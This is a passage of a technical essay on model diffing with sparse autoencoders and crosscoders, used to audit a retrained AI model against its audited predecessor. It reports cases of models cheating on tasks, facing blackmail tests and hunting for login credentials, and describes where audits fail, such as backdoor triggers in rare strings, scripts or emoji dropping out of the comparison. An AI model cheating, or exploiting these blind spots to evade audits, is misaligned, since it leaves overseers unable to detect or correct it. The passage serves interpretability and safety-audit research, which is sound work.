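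Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 repeats the checkpoint diff with less conclusive results. A latent for narrative storytelling had the second-largest increase on a blackmail test. Anthropic suggested that the model might be treating these scenarios as stories, but said the significance was unclear. In February 2026, Anthropic found no particularly concerning patterns in the diff for Claude Opus 4.6. Latents for factual accuracy and uncertainty had risen on honesty tests, an intended effect of the training, and a latent for spiritual content had risen across many kinds of test.

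In April 2026, Anthropic used the approach on Claude Mythos Preview to try to find which latents were behind an increase in some kinds of misbehaviour, including cheating on tasks, during post-training. It could not find a clear correlation between rises in activation and changes in behaviour. The effect of a latent on behaviour often changed over the course of post-training, so a rise in its activation did not reliably explain a change in behaviour. In some cases, a simple text search of the training data for phrases typical of the behaviour worked better.

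A latent's label can also be a poor guide to its effect at any one time. In one scenario, an earlier version of Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials. When Anthropic amplified the latent for unsafe and risky code, the model searched less because it began to refuse the task. An auditor who saw that latent become more active between two checkpoints could not have told from the label whether the model had become more reckless or more cautious. Both findings count against the premise that a matched feature has the same effect in both models, even for two models from a single training run.

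### What lineage supplies

Anthropic likens diffing a fine-tuned model to tracking the changes in a new edition of an encyclopedia, and diffing unrelated models to comparing the American edition with a French one. When the models are unrelated, an auditor loses, above all, a shared coordinate system.

In the toy model with a width of two, suppose the predecessor represents French text along (1, 0) and the retrained successor represents it along (0, 1). On a French passage of strength 2, their activations are (2, 0) and (0, 2). Subtracting the first from the second gives (−2, 2), which is longer than either activation, even though both models represent the same feature with the same strength. An SAE trained on such differences would mostly learn how the two models' axes differ.

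Comparing decoder vectors by angle fails for the same reason. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016. Nearly every latent shared by a retrained pair of equal width would therefore look like the few suspicious ones in Claude 3 Sonnet.

Common coordinates also make parts interchangeable. Dumas and colleagues gradually replaced the layers of the base version of Gemma 2 2B with those of the chat version, and the mixed models kept working. They began to follow instructions once half the layers had been replaced. When asked who had trained them, they first named OpenAI and gave the correct answer, Google, only after the replacement had passed layers 20 to 25. Layers from a separately trained model would receive activations in coordinates they had not been trained to use.

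Steering the older model with a direction from the newer one depends on the same property. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, the direction for the false baking belief made the base model endorse the belief too, which suggests that fine-tuning had activated something the base model could already represent. An auditor could not run this test on a latent exclusive to a retrained successor, because the latent's decoder vector for the predecessor is close to zero and its vector for the successor has no particular meaning in the predecessor's space.

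A model and its ancestor usually also have the same tokenizer and layers, so a researcher can pair their activations token by token and layer by layer. The change between them tends to be small compared with pretraining, although supervised fine-tuning of the Qwen models still produced a considerable number of new latents. The developer also knows which data produced the change. After retraining from scratch, the developer still knows the data, but it is the entire corpus, and there is no earlier stage to use as a baseline.

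| Tool | What it needs from the pair | After retraining from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on activation differences | common coordinates | meaningless |
| Extra loss term of Delta-Crosscoder | common coordinates | meaningless, though reserved latents and mixed training text remain possible |
| Angle between decoder vectors | common coordinates | meaningless |
| One SAE applied to both models | common coordinates | fails |
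| Stage-wise diffing | common coordinates, separate fine-tuning data | fails |
| Activations or layers moved between models | common coordinates, same width | fails unless a fitted map translates the activations |
| Relative decoder norms of a crosscoder | paired tokens | still defined |
| Amplified logits | common vocabulary | still works if the tokenizer is the same |

A retrained successor has its own ancestors, its base model and intermediate checkpoints, and an auditor can use every tool in the table to compare it with them. Diffing the successor against its base model shows what post-training changed. But the old audit covered the predecessor, not the successor's base model, so anything dangerous that the new pretraining introduced would be present in both models being compared.

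## What counts as the same feature in two separately trained models

To learn what new pretraining introduced, an auditor has to compare the successor with the audited predecessor. The two models' directions are unrelated, so the auditor needs a definition of "the same feature" that does not depend on coordinates. The auditor also needs some reason to believe that separately trained models share many features.

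### The same information in other coordinates

Suppose retraining the toy model of width two produces an exact copy, except that every activation is rotated by 90 degrees, so (x, y) becomes (−y, x).

| Feature | Direction in the predecessor | Direction in the successor |
|---|---|---|
| French text | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Legal wording | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| Rhymed verse | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, −0.6) |

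The French contract, at (3.2, 1.6) in the predecessor, is now at (−1.6, 3.2). The turn loses no information. A later layer of the predecessor could measure how French the contract is by taking the dot product with (1, −0.75), which gives 2. The successor's later layers have turned along with its activations, so they use (0.75, 1) and also arrive at 2. In general, for any rotation $Q$, activation $h$ and vector $r$ that a later layer reads with:

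$$(Qr)\cdot(Qh) = r\cdot h$$

The two models therefore give the same output for every input. Training adjusts a model based on its outputs, so it does little to select one version over the other.

Comparing angles here would miss true matches and produce a false one. The successor's direction for legal wording has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the predecessor's direction for verse, so an auditor who matched features by angle would apply the predecessor's label "rhymed verse" to the successor's legal-wording feature.

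Something similar happens in real models. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) compared the Goldfish models, small language models that share an architecture but each have their own language, vocabulary and training data. They ran translations of the same sentences through two models and looked for each sentence's nearest neighbour in the other model. In the raw coordinates, that neighbour was the right translation 0.2% of the time. After they applied a single rotation to one model's activations, fitted on about 4,000 other sentence pairs, this rose to 88.7%.

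### Four standards of sameness

Rotating a model does not change which inputs activate a feature, what the feature does to the output, or how it connects to other features, so any of these properties can be used to define "the same feature". Each standard in the table adds a condition to those above it.

| Standard | Condition it adds |
|---|---|
| Same inputs | Both features are active on the same tokens, and their strengths rise and fall together |
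| Same direction after mapping | A linear map fitted between the models carries one feature's direction to the other's |
| Same effect | Steering each model with its own direction changes behaviour in the same way |
| Same circuit | The same earlier features produce it, and the same later features use it |

Crosscoders rely on the same-inputs standard. Lindsey and colleagues contrast it with earlier work that treated a feature as the same only if it kept its direction from layer to layer. An ordinary crosscoder gives each latent a single strength for both models, so researchers who use one are assuming, without testing, that its shared latents meet the standard. To test this, they have to compute the strength from each model alone and check whether the two values agree.

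The way active latents are selected can change the result of a comparison between methods. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary on four language models and compared it with SPARC, an earlier method of the same kind. The activation strengths of SPARC's latents correlated more strongly across models when the active latents were selected jointly for all four models, but SharedSAE's correlated more strongly when they were selected separately for each model.

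Even genuine agreement between two latents on inputs depends on the text used to compare them. Suppose one latent of the predecessor is active when a person in the text is lying. One latent of the successor is active in the same places, but also when the successor itself gives an answer it represents as false. The two latents would agree on every token of web pages and novels. They would differ only in conversations where the successor lies, which the comparison text may not include.

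Philosophers call a version of this difficulty the disjunction problem. If an inner state occurs in response to horses and also to cows seen at night, the triggers alone don't determine whether it means "horse" or "horse or cow at night". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises this problem against claims that separately trained networks share representations, and suggests that testing such claims may require checking what a network does with a representation in a task.

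The mapping standard starts with the kind of fit that Zhou and colleagues made. The researcher runs the same text through both models and looks for the matrix $T$ and the constant vector $c$ that best predict one model's activations from the other's:

$$\min_{T,\,c}\ \sum_i \left\|T h_i^P + c - h_i^S\right\|^2$$

In the toy example, the best $T$ is the 90-degree rotation, which maps each of the three directions exactly onto its counterpart. With real models, the result depends on which maps the researcher allows. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the rotation with an unrestricted linear map, the average squared error fell from 0.69 to 0.44, but the share of correct translations also fell, from 88.7% to 81.4%. They suggest that the unrestricted map stretches some axes more than others, which distorts the angles the search depends on.

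This standard is hard to apply to a feature that the successor has lost, because the map assigns a destination to every direction, including those with no counterpart. If the successor no longer had a feature for rhymed verse, the map might send the old direction to a mixture of short lines and poetic vocabulary. A destination is therefore evidence of a match only if one of the successor's own features lies there. Rare features cause the opposite error, a missed match. The fit minimises the average error, so a feature that is active on one token in 100,000 has almost no influence on it, and the map may send its direction to the wrong place even though the successor has the same feature.

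Jiralerspong and Bricken combine mapping and steering in an exclusivity score. They fit a linear map between the models without using the crosscoder, use it to carry a latent's decoder vector from one model to the other, and steer each model with its own version of the vector. A language model rates how similar the resulting answers are on a scale from 1 to 5, and the score is 6 minus this rating. A score of 5 means the latent's effect did not transfer, which may be because the other model lacks the feature or because the map handles that direction badly. Jiralerspong and Bricken present the score as a proxy, because nobody has a list of the features that two real models share.

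Zhou and colleagues tested effects by moving activations between models instead of single directions. They gave an English model a sentence about the capital of one country and a German model a sentence about the capital of another. At the German country name, they replaced the German model's activations with rotated activations from the English model. The capital of the English model's country became more likely as an answer in 85% of cases. When the replacement activations came from the German model's own run on that country, this happened in 98% of cases. It happened in about half of cases with random activations and in fewer than half with unrotated English ones. Across five target languages, the rotated activations succeeded in 66 to 85% of cases.

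These results are somewhat weaker than they sound. Zhou and colleagues describe the intervention as flipping the prediction, but they count any increase in probability, however small. They also chose the starting layer that gave the best results for each language. With a fixed starting layer, the German figure was 80%. Still, the rotation carried over to single words and facts, which is notable because they had fitted it on whole sentences from other kinds of text.

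Steering can miss differences in what activates a feature. Suppose both models have a feature for dangerous requests, and both refuse when a researcher steers with it. The predecessor might compute the feature from what the user is trying to achieve, and the successor from a set of alarming words. Steering activates the feature directly and bypasses whatever normally produces it, so the two features would still pass the test. But if a user asked for something dangerous in innocent-sounding words, only the predecessor would refuse.

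An auditor who compared circuits would notice the difference. There is some evidence that circuits recur across models. Lindsey and colleagues cite work that found the same kinds of attention heads in different transformers, including heads that attend to the previous token. But the same-circuit standard can be too strict. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash arrange their layers so differently that they could hardly carry out a long computation in identical steps. If the successor reached the same result through different steps, an auditor using this standard would flag a difference that might not matter.

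### Lacking a representation and lacking a concept

A feature can fail all four standards even when both models have learned the concept it represents. When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Qwen3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party that was exclusive to Qwen. They claim only that Qwen has a distinct direction for this concept, with no direct linear counterpart in Llama, and that the direction goes with a difference in behaviour. They caution that this does not mean Llama lacks the concept.

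In the toy model, the predecessor represents a French contract as French plus legal wording. A successor trained on many more French contracts might develop a separate direction for them that is not the sum of the other two. This would be a new representation of an old concept, and the predecessor might answer questions about French contracts just as well as the successor. An exclusive latent is therefore a reason to test for a new ability or habit, but it does not prove that one exists.

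A successor might also gain a new ability without any new features, which is worse for an auditor. For example, it might combine old features for chemistry, planning and persuasion in a way its predecessor could not. The resulting ability could be dangerous, but the diff would have no new feature to flag.

A missing latent is even weaker evidence, because both models may have the representation and the dictionary may have failed to learn it for one of them.

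### Dictionaries that differ between training runs

It is easiest to see how often dictionaries miss features when there is only one model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on activations of the small model Pythia 160M. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the seed, which determines the random initial weights. Because both SAEs described the same activations, their directions could be compared. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents to maximize their average similarity. They counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder vectors gave the same pairing, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

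Only 42% of the latents were shared, and for Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 latents, 30% were. An auditor who trained a separate SAE on each model and matched their latents by this rule could therefore find no match for 58 to 70% of the latents, even if the two models were identical.

At least some of the unmatched latents were meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description could predict fairly reliably which passages activated it. The most similar latent in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10. Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one of them appeared in none of the others. The overlap shrank as the dictionaries grew, which is a problem for diffing because large dictionaries are the ones that might contain rare features.

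Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2, and measured how often each latent of one SAE reappeared in the others. The average was 75%, but most latents reappeared in nearly every SAE and a smaller group in almost none. Switching off a number of stable latents damaged the SAE's reconstruction of GPT-2's activations far more than switching off four times as many unstable ones.

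The unstable latents did not recur individually across runs, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space each time. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the SAEs were often dividing one region in different ways. It makes little sense to ask whether two models have the same feature in such a region, because even two dictionaries for one model divide it into different features.

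The unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. They may have little effect on a model's average performance, but they matter for an audit because the trigger of a backdoor could well be a rare string of this kind.

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem, but the dictionary it learns still depends on the seed. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their dedicated feature crosscoder on Llama and Qwen three times. The latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all three runs. A latent for American exceptionalism in Llama appeared in two, as did several narrower latents for Chinese political positions.

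### How far separately trained models converge

Better dictionaries would not help if most features had no counterpart in the other model. The best-known argument that most features do have counterparts is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues put forward in 2024. It holds that networks' representations converge as the networks grow and learn from more data, even if some learn from text and others from images.

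Huh and colleagues based this partly on a test with 1,024 captioned images. For each image, they used a vision model to find the ten most similar images and a language model to find the ten captions most similar to the image's caption. They then counted how many of those captions belonged to those images. The overlap was larger for more capable language models.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that this agreement falls sharply in a larger collection. A language model and a vision model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items, but only 0.8% among 15 million. In the small collection, the ten nearest items are the nearest 1%, and often share only a broad category with the original. In the large one, the ten nearest are close matches, but the models may match on different details. For example, the vision model might pick cars in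 the same pose while the language model picks descriptions of the same make. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% at every collection size, the agreement stayed stable. They conclude that the two kinds of model share coarse categories but organise the details differently.

But an auditor usually compares two language models, and for such pairs the same study supports convergence. When the collection grew, pairs of models that worked with the same kind of data still shared 35 to 62% of their neighbours. Given captions of photographs, six language models from different families also ranked the similarities within each category, such as one breed of dog, in nearly the same order, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98.

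Some measures of similarity make models look more alike than they are. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that many scores rise with model width even when the activations are random. Taking the best score over all pairs of layers inflates the result further, especially in deep models. To correct for this, they shuffled the inputs of one model and measured how high a score chance alone could produce. After the correction, measures of overall geometry no longer showed language and vision models converging as they grew, but measures of which items are neighbours still showed agreement.

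*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) generalizes the dispute by arranging the criteria for alignment in a hierarchy. It points out that the hypothesis is about agreement at the top of the hierarchy, while the evidence for it comes from a criterion near the bottom. Arguments for diff-based audits can easily make the same mistake by treating evidence that models group sentences alike as evidence that they have the same features.

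Zhou and colleagues measured the similarity of language models with centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, the researcher makes a table $K$ of the dot products between the activations of every pair of inputs, after subtracting the average activation. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle K^P, K^S\rangle}{\|K^P\|\,\|K^S\|}$$

Rotating a model leaves every dot product unchanged, so the toy predecessor and its rotated copy have a CKA of 1. On translated sentences, the last layers of the Goldfish models had an average CKA of 0.78, compared with 0.17 when Zhou and colleagues shuffled the sentence pairs. Similarity increased with the amount of training data. Five models with about a billion parameters each, from five research groups and in five languages, had a CKA of 0.71, compared with 0.18 for shuffled pairs.

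Zhou and colleagues also compared the English Goldfish model with Pythia-160M, and the Chinese one with a Chinese version of Pythia. The models in each pair had the same language, width and number of layers, but different tokenizers, training data and training procedures. Their similarity was high at the first and last layers and dipped in the middle, although it stayed above the shuffled level throughout. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the models represent inputs and outputs similarly but process them differently in between. The middle layers matter most for diffing because researchers usually train crosscoders on them.

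Two pairs of small models are not much evidence, and the middle layers did not diverge in the comparisons within the Goldfish family. CKA was steady across the layers, and the rotation worked best in the middle, where it matched up to 98% of English sentences to their French translations. The middle layers may diverge only when the training recipe changes. If so, a successor retrained with mostly the same data and tokenizer would be easier to compare with its predecessor than a model from another company would be.

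Changes that a developer might not consider large can affect whether two models share features. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, trained SAEs on diffusion language models, which write a text by refining all of it at once. Two models with the same architecture and data but different training losses had nearly unrelated SAE features, with an average similarity of 0.08. Two pairs with similar losses but very different sizes and architectures had higher similarities of 0.15 and 0.23, though these are also low.

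Model size may matter as well. Lindsey and colleagues (2024) trained a single crosscoder on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of increasing size. Each latent had 30 decoder norms, which showed where in the three models it was present. The researchers factorized these norms into a few patterns that, added together in varying amounts, reproduce the norms of each latent. With four patterns, one covered the early layers of all three models and another covered the later layers of all three. The other two covered the middle layers, one for the smallest model and one for the two larger models. This suggests that larger models form new kinds of representation in their middle layers.

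Lindsey and colleagues call this analysis very preliminary and had not yet looked at what those latents represented. They also used the L1 penalty, which later work found can split one shared concept into two exclusive latents. Such splitting would exaggerate the differences, but it doesn't explain why they were concentrated in the middle layers. The result also agrees with the dip between Goldfish and Pythia, which Zhou, Salhan and colleagues found with a different method.

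*SharedSAE* provides the strongest evidence at the level of individual latents. Ognev and colleagues trained one dictionary on versions of Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma with about a billion parameters each, which came from different developers and had different tokenizers. They found that the shared dictionary retained 96.6% of the variance explained by four separate SAEs, and that all four models used most of its latents about equally. But the training rewarded the dictionary for reconstructing each model's activations from the other models' latents. The experiment therefore shows that these models can be forced to share a dictionary with little loss of reconstruction quality, but not that they have the same features.

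### The convergence that a diff-based audit needs

Premise 2 of the audit argument requires the diff to match every part of the successor to a part of the predecessor or flag it as new. This is possible even if the models have nothing in common, since a perfect diff would then flag everything and the auditor would start again. But each feature in the layers the diff covers must either have a counterpart or clearly lack one. A feature that overlaps with parts of three old features does neither, and the experiments with different seeds suggest that such cases are common even within one model.

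High average similarity cannot establish that two models have the same features. In a dictionary with 200 active latents per token, like Jiralerspong and Bricken's, a latent that is active on one token in 100,000 accounts for about one in 20 million of all latent activations. A pair of models could differ in thousands of such latents and still get nearly the same CKA, neighbour overlap and variance explained as a pair that agrees on all of them.

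The part of the target activations that the Goldfish rotation failed to predict raises the same concern. In a middle layer, it was 79 to 93% as large as the activations themselves, and about 70% of it lay outside the 50 directions in which the target model's activations varied most. The researchers consider it largely irrelevant to the model's function, and their results on translations and capitals support this for common content. But a rare feature adds little to the overall variation, so an auditor would expect to find it outside those 50 directions.

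The evidence for convergence therefore does not establish premise 2. Two language models probably share most of their frequent features under the same-inputs standard, particularly if they were trained similarly. This is enough for screening, because a crosscoder can match many features, and those left unmatched can point to real differences. Certification would need the same result for rare features, which none of these studies tested separately. It would also need matched features to have the same effects, as premise 3 requires. For separately trained models, the direct evidence on this is mostly limited to facts such as capitals in models with 125 million parameters.

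## Matching tokens, layers and activation scales

A crosscoder can learn that two models share a feature only from matched pairs of activations. The two activations in a pair must come from the same point in the same text and from layers that do similar work, and they must be similar in scale. A fine-tuned model and its ancestor usually meet these conditions automatically. When a model is retrained from scratch, the researcher has to construct the pairs, and poorly matched pairs can create false differences or hide real ones.

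### Pairing tokens by their text

Suppose both models read a sentence that contains the year 1989. One tokenizer has a single token for "1989", and the other cuts it into "198" and "9". From that point on, the second model's token count runs one ahead, so pairing the tokens by position would compare unrelated words. Jiralerspong and Bricken pair stretches of text instead. Their algorithm moves through both token sequences at once and repeats these steps:

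1. Skip special tokens and whitespace tokens in both sequences.
2. Convert the next token of each model back into text. If the texts agree, pair the two activations and move on.
3. If they disagree, add another token to whichever stretch has the shorter text, and compare again until the texts agree.
4. Pair the activations at the last token of each stretch, discard the others, and continue from there.

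In the example, "1989" does not match "198". The second stretch is shorter, so the algorithm adds the next token, "9", to it, and the two stretches then match. The algorithm pairs the first model's activation at "1989" with the second model's activation at "9" and discards the one at "198".

The last token is the natural choice because these models process text from left to right. The second model has not yet processed the whole year at "198", but by "9" both models have processed the same characters and must predict the same continuation. Jiralerspong and Bricken say only that they hope the last token's activation captures the meaning of the whole stretch of text.

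They tested the algorithm on 1,000 texts from their mix of web pages and chats. It aligned 99.2% of the texts for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and 99.1% for GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Of the 17 failures across the two tests, 14 were chats and 14 contained special characters, such as curly quotation marks, emoji, arrows or the line-drawing symbols used to print tables. Several were in Korean or Chinese.

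If two stretches of tokens never match, the algorithm keeps the pairs it has already made and drops the rest of the text. An emoji in a user's opening message could therefore remove the model's entire answer from the comparison.

These success rates count texts and don't measure how many tokens end up in a pair. Ognev and colleagues measured this when they extended the algorithm to four models. They limited each stretch to 16 tokens and moved on to the next chunk of text after a failure. About 99.9% of the chunks aligned fully, and in 93% of the stretches every model had one token. The pairs covered 91 to 93% of each model's tokens. Most of the missing tokens were inside longer stretches, and special and whitespace tokens made up another 2 to 3%.

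The corpus was English educational web text, which is an easy case. Seven of the nine failures came from its few passages in other scripts: five Khmer phrases, a Hebrew word with vowel points and the name of a Lao royal. Tokenizers often split a rare character into several tokens, each holding some of its bytes. Until all the bytes are present, the text contains a placeholder that matches nothing in the other models. The other two failures were 17-digit numbers, which exceeded the 16-token limit because Qwen3 and Gemma 3 split them into single digits. The failure rate would presumably be much higher on a corpus of Khmer conversations.

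### What the pairing leaves out

The special tokens that the algorithm discards include the chat template's markers, which show where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. Minder and colleagues found that some chat-specific latents in Gemma 2 2B related to these template tokens. A diff that skips special tokens may therefore miss a difference concentrated there, for example if the computation that determines whether the successor refuses happens at the last marker before its answer.

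Reusing the predecessor's tokenizer solves only part of this problem. For example, nearly all ordinary tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and V4 would pair one to one, but V4's added special tokens have no counterpart. Templates can also contain ordinary words, such as a default system prompt. If these words differ, the two texts never match and the algorithm drops the conversation. An auditor could avoid this by aligning each message separately and pairing the template markers by function, such as by matching the last token before the answer in each model.

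Discarding the activations inside a stretch probably does less harm, because later tokens can draw on earlier ones, but a feature active at "198" may no longer be active at "9". Different tokenizers can also lead the models to learn different features. A model that reads numbers digit by digit may have a feature for a digit's position within a number, which a model with a single token for "1989" needs less often. A latent for this feature would be truly exclusive to one model, but it would reflect the tokenizer and waste a reviewer's time.

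Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that the failures do not prevent auditors from discovering safety-critical features, because these features are also active on similar text that does align, and 100 million pairs provide enough of it. This is convincing for habits that appear in many contexts, but less so for a backdoor triggered by a string of emoji, or for a model that gives dangerous advice only in a language with a rare script, since such behaviour would appear in the text most likely to drop out. The auditor can at least save the dropped text and test the successor's behaviour on it separately.

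### Choosing which layers to compare

Researchers usually take one layer from each model, often near the middle. Jiralerspong and Bricken, for example, paired layer 12 of GPT-OSS-20B with layer 16 of the DeepSeek model. A more general rule is to pair layers at the same relative depth, so layer 10 of a 20-layer model goes with layer 20 of a 40-layer model.

Wolfram and Schein (2025) provide the best evidence for this rule in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*. They ran 2,048 web texts through 24 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For each text, they recorded the ten other texts with the most similar activations at every layer. These neighbours changed from layer to layer within a model, but tended to be similar at corresponding depths of different models. This pattern was statistically significant for every pair of models.

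The correspondence between layers is only roughly proportional. In the example that Wolfram and Schein discuss most, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of the ten neighbours of one text. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and Gemma-2-9B has 42, so strict proportion would have paired layer 10 with layer 13. Layers 30 and 40, which are almost a proportional match, shared six neighbours. Wolfram and Schein describe the sequence of representations as stretched and squeezed to fit each architecture.

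Pairing the wrong layers can make a feature that both models share look exclusive to either one. Suppose the predecessor represents French text from layer 8 on, and by layer 14 it also represents legal wording and the language of its planned answer. The successor represents French text and legal wording at layer 10, but represents the language of its planned answer only in later layers. Pairing the successor's layer 10 with the predecessor's layer 8 makes legal wording look exclusive to the successor, while pairing it with layer 14 makes the language of the planned answer look exclusive to the predecessor. No single layer of the predecessor matches the successor's layer 10, even though both models have all three features.

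In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained crosscoders on layers 12 and 16 of a single model, Pythia-1.4B, as if the layers came from two models. With a weak L1 penalty on the sum of the decoder norms, 7% of the latents were exclusive to layer 12 and 21% to layer 16. About 2,700 latents were active per token, so these dictionaries were hardly sparse. With a stronger penalty and about 63 active latents, the shares fell to 0.02% and 1%. A crosscoder that kept a fixed number of latents active had no exclusive latents. A mismatch of four layers can therefore add many false differences to a diff, but this depends heavily on how the researcher enforces sparsity.

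### Learning the layer map

Researchers can also learn from data which layers correspond. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, introduce a method called MATCHA, which predicts every layer of one model from a weighted mixture of all layers of another. If the predecessor is the source and the successor the target, the prediction for the successor's layer $\ell$ is:

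$$\hat h_\ell^S = F\Big(\sum_m \alpha_{\ell m}\, h_m^P\Big), \qquad \sum_m \alpha_{\ell m} = 1$$

Here $h_m^P$ is the predecessor's activation at layer $m$, and the weight $\alpha_{\ell m}$ is that layer's share of the mixture. All layers share $F$, a learned map between the two activation spaces. The weights form a table with one row per successor layer, which a researcher can read directly. MATCHA calculates a new table for each prompt.

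Sudakov and colleagues trained these maps for all 42 ordered pairs of seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They avoided having to align tokens by using only the last token of each prompt. To test a map, they applied it to a new prompt's activations and checked whether the target model's real activation nearest to the result came from the same prompt. The table shows how often it did, in percent, with the pairs grouped by number of layers.

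| How layers are matched | Equal depth | Deeper to shallower | Shallower to deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATCHA | 83.3 | 84.7 | 80.8 |
| Relative depth | 72.7 | 75.7 | 68.6 |
| Counting back from the last layer | 71.6 | 75.9 | not possible |
| Fixed mixture weighted by CKA | 54.4 | 63.4 | 56.7 |
| Relative depth, with a separate linear map per layer (Command-V) | 54.1 | 61.7 | 62.7 |
| Optimal transport (HOT) | 3.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

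The comparison with relative depth in the second row is the most informative, because that version differs from MATCHA only in its layer map. MATCHA led it by 9 to 12 percentage points, but by only about one point on a measure based on the predicted next tokens, so the better layer map had much less effect on the target model's predictions.

The learned tables mostly followed relative depth, but each target layer drew on a band of neighbouring source layers. Scores fell considerably when Sudakov and colleagues kept only the strongest source layer for each target layer, though this is a harsh test because they had trained the map to use mixtures. The comparison with relative depth is fairer, but part of MATCHA's lead came from adapting the table to the prompt. Versions with one fixed table for all prompts did significantly worse than the full method.

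One reason for the bands is that the residual stream accumulates results, and two models can add the same features to it in a different order or over a different number of layers. In the earlier example, the successor's layer 10 would be easier to predict from the predecessor's layers 8 and 14 together than from either alone. But neighbouring layers are also similar, and averaging several may improve a prediction simply by cancelling noise. A band therefore doesn't prove that the work of one layer is spread over several layers in the other model.

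MATCHA had the largest advantage over relative depth when the two models came from different families. Relative depth may be good enough for a retrained successor whose architecture is similar to its predecessor's, although models in the same family can also share weights or teachers, which would make them easier to match. Pairs that included the Gemma model scored lower, and their layer maps were less clear.

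A change of architecture could make any fixed rule for matching layers doubtful. Matching by relative depth would pair layer 22 of the 43-layer DeepSeek-V4-Flash with layer 20 of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, where that model's encoder half ends. The models in these studies had no such break in the middle, so the results provide little evidence about whether the two layers have comparable functions.

The choice of depth also affects how similar two models appear. In an early version of their experiment, Ognev and colleagues reconstructed one model's activations from another model's latents. This explained on average 65% of the variance at middle layers and 60% at layers about 85% of the way through the model. An auditor who compares only one pair of layers will also miss any difference that appears elsewhere. Training a crosscoder on several layers of each model, as Lindsey and colleagues did with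 models of three sizes, would reduce both problems but take more compute. A feature that forms at layer 8 in one model and layer 12 in the other could then count as shared.

### Putting activations on the same scale

Two models can perform the same computation with activations of very different lengths, because transformer layers rescale their input before using it. A crosscoder's training loss, however, adds up the squared reconstruction errors of both models. If one model's activations are ten times as long as the other's, the same relative error counts a hundred times as much for that model, and training will concentrate on reducing its errors.

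Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore multiply each model's activations by a constant, chosen so that the median length is the same for both:

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_1+d_2}{2}}$$

Here $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the widths of the two models. For the DeepSeek model and GPT-OSS-20B, with widths of 4,096 and 2,880, the target length is about 59.

Without this step, the decoder norms would reflect the models' different activation scales. If the successor's activations were twice as long throughout, a feature that both models represent equally well would have a decoder vector twice as long in the successor. Its $\Delta$ would be 0.75, above the loosest cut-off for exclusive latents (0.7), so nearly every shared latent would be wrongly counted as a difference between the models.

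Minder and colleagues saw a mild form of this shift. Their chat model had longer activations than its base model, which moved the whole distribution of relative norms towards the chat model. They interpret the shift as a real effect of chat training amplifying representations that both models shared. Equalising the median lengths would hide such an effect. This matters little for separately trained models, because their overall scales have no common meaning.

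Rescaling the activations does not guarantee that both models influence equally which latents become active. If one encoder produces larger numbers, the latents with the highest scores will mostly be those that describe its model.

Ognev and colleagues measured how far this can go. The typical activation lengths of their four models differed by up to three orders of magnitude. When they simply added up the strengths from the four encoders, Gemma 3 supplied 93% of the total and Qwen3 7%, leaving almost nothing for Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2. Rescaling the activations beforehand overcorrected, with Gemma's share falling to 7% and Llama's rising to 40%. They then divided each model's list of strengths by its own length before adding the lists:

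$$\text{score} = \sum_m \frac{a_m}{\|a_m\|}$$

Here, $a_m$ is the list of latent strengths that model $m$'s encoder produces for a token. Every model now has the same total influence, 25% in this case.

An auditor who looked only at reconstruction, the usual quality measure, would hardly have noticed the imbalance. Relative to separate SAEs, the dictionary retained 91.9% of the variance explained when Gemma determined nearly all the active latents, and 93.0% when all four models had equal influence. A diff with this imbalance would probably miss differences, because features found only in the less influential model would rarely be among the active latents.

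Ognev and colleagues also trained an ordinary crosscoder on the same models. It explained 68 to 69% of the variance for three of them but only 23% for Gemma. Whatever the cause, a diff based on this crosscoder would miss most of what is specific to Gemma.

### Outlier activations

Scaling each model's activations by a constant does not correct for extreme values within a model. In Qwen models, Jiralerspong and Bricken found activations with norms up to ten times the median, especially at the first token of a text. In a squared-error loss, one such activation can count as much as a hundred ordinary ones. They excluded from the loss any activation whose norm was more than twice the median of its batch.

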